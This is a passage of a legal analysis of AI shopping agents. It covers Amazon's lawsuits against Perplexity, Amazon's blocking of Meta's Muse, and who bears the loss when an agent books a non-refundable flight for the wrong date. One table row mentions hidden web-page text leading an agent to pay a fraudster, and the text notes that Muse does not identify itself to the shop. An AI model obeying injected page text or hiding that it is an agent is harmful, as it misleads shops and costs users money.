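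On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of covertly intruding into Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California statute. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company logged in to Facebook accounts with the users' permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had objected.

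Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case on March 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both statutes, and she barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit paused her order about a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

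On August 4, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the judges thought the customers had, through their own computers. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and distinguished *Power Ventures* on its facts. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people who use agents criminals.

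Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, including its finding that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter shops. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves customers, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones who entered the site.

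On September 20, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, and showed customers who sent Muse to the store a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law.

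Amazon has a stronger contract claim against its customers than against Perplexity. Customers accepted Amazon's terms when they opened their accounts, so Amazon can probably close the account of someone who keeps sending a banned agent. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or wrongly caused customers to break them. A purchase already made by a banned agent is probably still a valid sale if Amazon took the order and shipped the goods.

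Amazon has reasonable concerns about security and honesty. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The comparison leaves out the customer, who already has an Amazon account and may shop there. Amazon also objects that agents skip its personalised pages, but customers might prefer to skip them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Amazon's own agent, "Buy For Me", sends customers' payment and address details to other merchants so that customers can buy those merchants' goods without leaving Amazon.

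Smaller sites may follow Amazon's example. After the March order, the law firm Cooley, in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), advised websites that want to keep agents out to consider terms that explicitly prohibit them. According to Goldman, a site has good reason to want the law to back its clear wishes, but if every site sets its own conditions of entry, people could break a contract during ordinary browsing without knowing it.

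### An agent buys a ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a shop does admit the agent, and the agent makes a mistake. For example, a traveller asks for a flight on April 3, but her agent confuses the American and European date formats and buys a $300 non-refundable ticket for March 4.

If a consumer's AI agent buys an airline ticket by mistake, contract law will probably hold her to the purchase. The airline received an ordinary order and had no reason to suspect an error. UETA's protection for people who make mistakes with someone else's machine does not clearly help, since the faulty machine was her own. A signed mandate could even count against her if it set a maximum price but no date.

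EU consumers who buy online usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. The rule doesn't mention agents, but consumers can use it to undo many of the purchases an agent makes by mistake. If the agent had bought a coat in the wrong size, the traveller could send it back, though they might have to pay the postage. Since June 19, 2026, traders have also had to put a clearly labelled withdrawal function on their websites.

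The right to withdraw does not cover her flight, because the Consumer Rights Directive excludes passenger transport from most of its rules. The directive also gives no right to withdraw from a hotel booking or a concert ticket for a particular date. Sellers set aside a room or a seat, and might not find another buyer after a late cancellation. Consumers therefore lack the right for the purchases where an agent's error over a date does the most damage.

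The directive's rule on order buttons does apply to flights. The button must make clear that the customer will have to pay, or the customer is not bound by the contract. The airline's button may have said "pay now", but only the agent saw it. A court could insist that the warning reach a human, but it seems more likely to treat the agent's click as the traveller's, because the airline could not otherwise tell which of its sales were binding.

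The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to let customers cancel within 24 hours without a penalty or to hold a fare for that long without payment. The rule covers bookings made directly with the airline at least a week before departure. It would protect a traveller whose AI agent made a mistaken booking, if she noticed in time. If the agent had used an online travel agency, she would depend on that company's policy.

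American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder did not benefit. Similarly, under the rules for debit cards and bank transfers, payments by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

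Both sets of rules speak of a "person" other than the customer. A bank could borrow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and argue that an AI agent is a tool, so the traveller made the payment herself. The court confined its ruling to computer access, but the result would probably be the same if the agent did count as a person, since she gave it her card. Other cases could come out differently:

| What happened | Was the payment unauthorised? |
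|---|---|
| The agent booked the wrong date | Probably not, because the traveller let it use the card to buy a flight |
| The agent booked a flight after she had told her bank that its access was over | Probably yes |
| A thief stole the card number from the agent's provider and used it elsewhere | Yes, though she should report it promptly |
| Hidden text on a web page made the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear, because the fraudster caused the payment but her own agent made it |

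Credit card customers can also dispute a charge if the seller did not deliver what it agreed to. That would help in the last case if nothing arrived, but not with the flight, because the airline is ready to provide the seat the agent bought.

The traveller's best argument against the agent's provider is that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction, but the provider's terms may disclaim responsibility for purchases. In the EU, a supplier of a digital service has to provide what it promised and what consumers can reasonably expect, but the usual remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the subscription. Whether she can also recover the $300 depends on national law. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from December 9, 2026, expressly include software, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not the price of a wasted ticket.

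### The European Law Institute's model rules

In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes improvements to European law, published non-binding guiding principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Like article 7 of the Model Law, they attribute what the assistant does to the consumer who uses it. They also keep ordinary consumer law in place, so a trader would still have a duty to give information when a consumer shops through a program.

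The institute's approach also places duties on the assistant's supplier. Consumers should be able to control the assistant's criteria and to learn of conflicts of interest, such as payments from sellers it recommends. The institute's 2023 interim report proposed that traders should not bar digital assistants by default. Such a rule would have required Amazon to justify its ban.

For the wrong-date ticket, attribution favours the airline, and control over the agent helps the traveller only if she uses it. She could catch the mistake if the agent showed her "March 4, non-refundable" and waited for approval, but if she had told it to buy without asking, she would again have to argue with its provider.

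### Do consumers need new rules?

The Future of Privacy Forum argues that existing American law applies to agents' purchases, and that providers have reasons to prevent errors, which is partly why many agents still do not act entirely on their own. Antitrust and consumer protection law might already apply if a provider took secret payments from sellers or favoured its own goods. Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. The fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

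UNCITRAL's guide warns more generally against having two legal regimes, with different requirements depending on whether a human took part in the contract. A special right to cancel agents' purchases would create that division. Sellers would have to work out which customers had used an agent, and some customers who changed their minds would claim to have used one.

The guide allows for laws that address problems specific to automated systems, and it leaves consumer protection to each country. The wrong-date ticket is a fair argument for such a law. The traveller gave a clear instruction and the airline did nothing wrong, yet she may lose $300 because of a product whose provider disclaims liability for it. She could not negotiate the provider's terms, and $300 is too little to justify a lawsuit.

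Four kinds of new rule could help, though each has a drawback. The first would require agents to identify themselves to shops. An airline could then require human approval for a non-refundable ticket. But a shop that can recognise agents can also block them or show them higher prices, so this rule would be much fairer to consumers if the law also limited those responses.

A short reversal period would be the most direct remedy, and the airlines' 24-hour rule shows that an industry can operate with one. But agents could overuse it. A person rarely books ten flights and cancels nine, but an agent could do this for every user while it waited for prices to fall. A period of an hour or two, and a duty to notify the user of each purchase immediately, would catch many errors and leave less time for speculation.

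Registration would let consumers and shops find out who is responsible for an agent, and a registration authority could require the agent's provider to carry insurance. But registration would be hard to apply to people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. It would also favour large companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor.

A simpler rule would make a provider refund the loss when its agent departs from a clear, recorded instruction. In the traveller's case, the log shows April 3 and the ticket is for March 4, so the facts would be easy to prove. The airline would keep its sale, and the provider, which is best placed to add a check on dates, would bear the cost. Subscriptions might cost a little more, and cautious providers might ask for approval too often. The rule would not help someone who asked for "a flight in early spring", because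 no one could show that the agent had departed from the instruction.

The European Union could consider such rules as part of the Digital Fairness Act, a planned revision of consumer law for online services. The European Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so travellers will probably depend on the present rules for several years.
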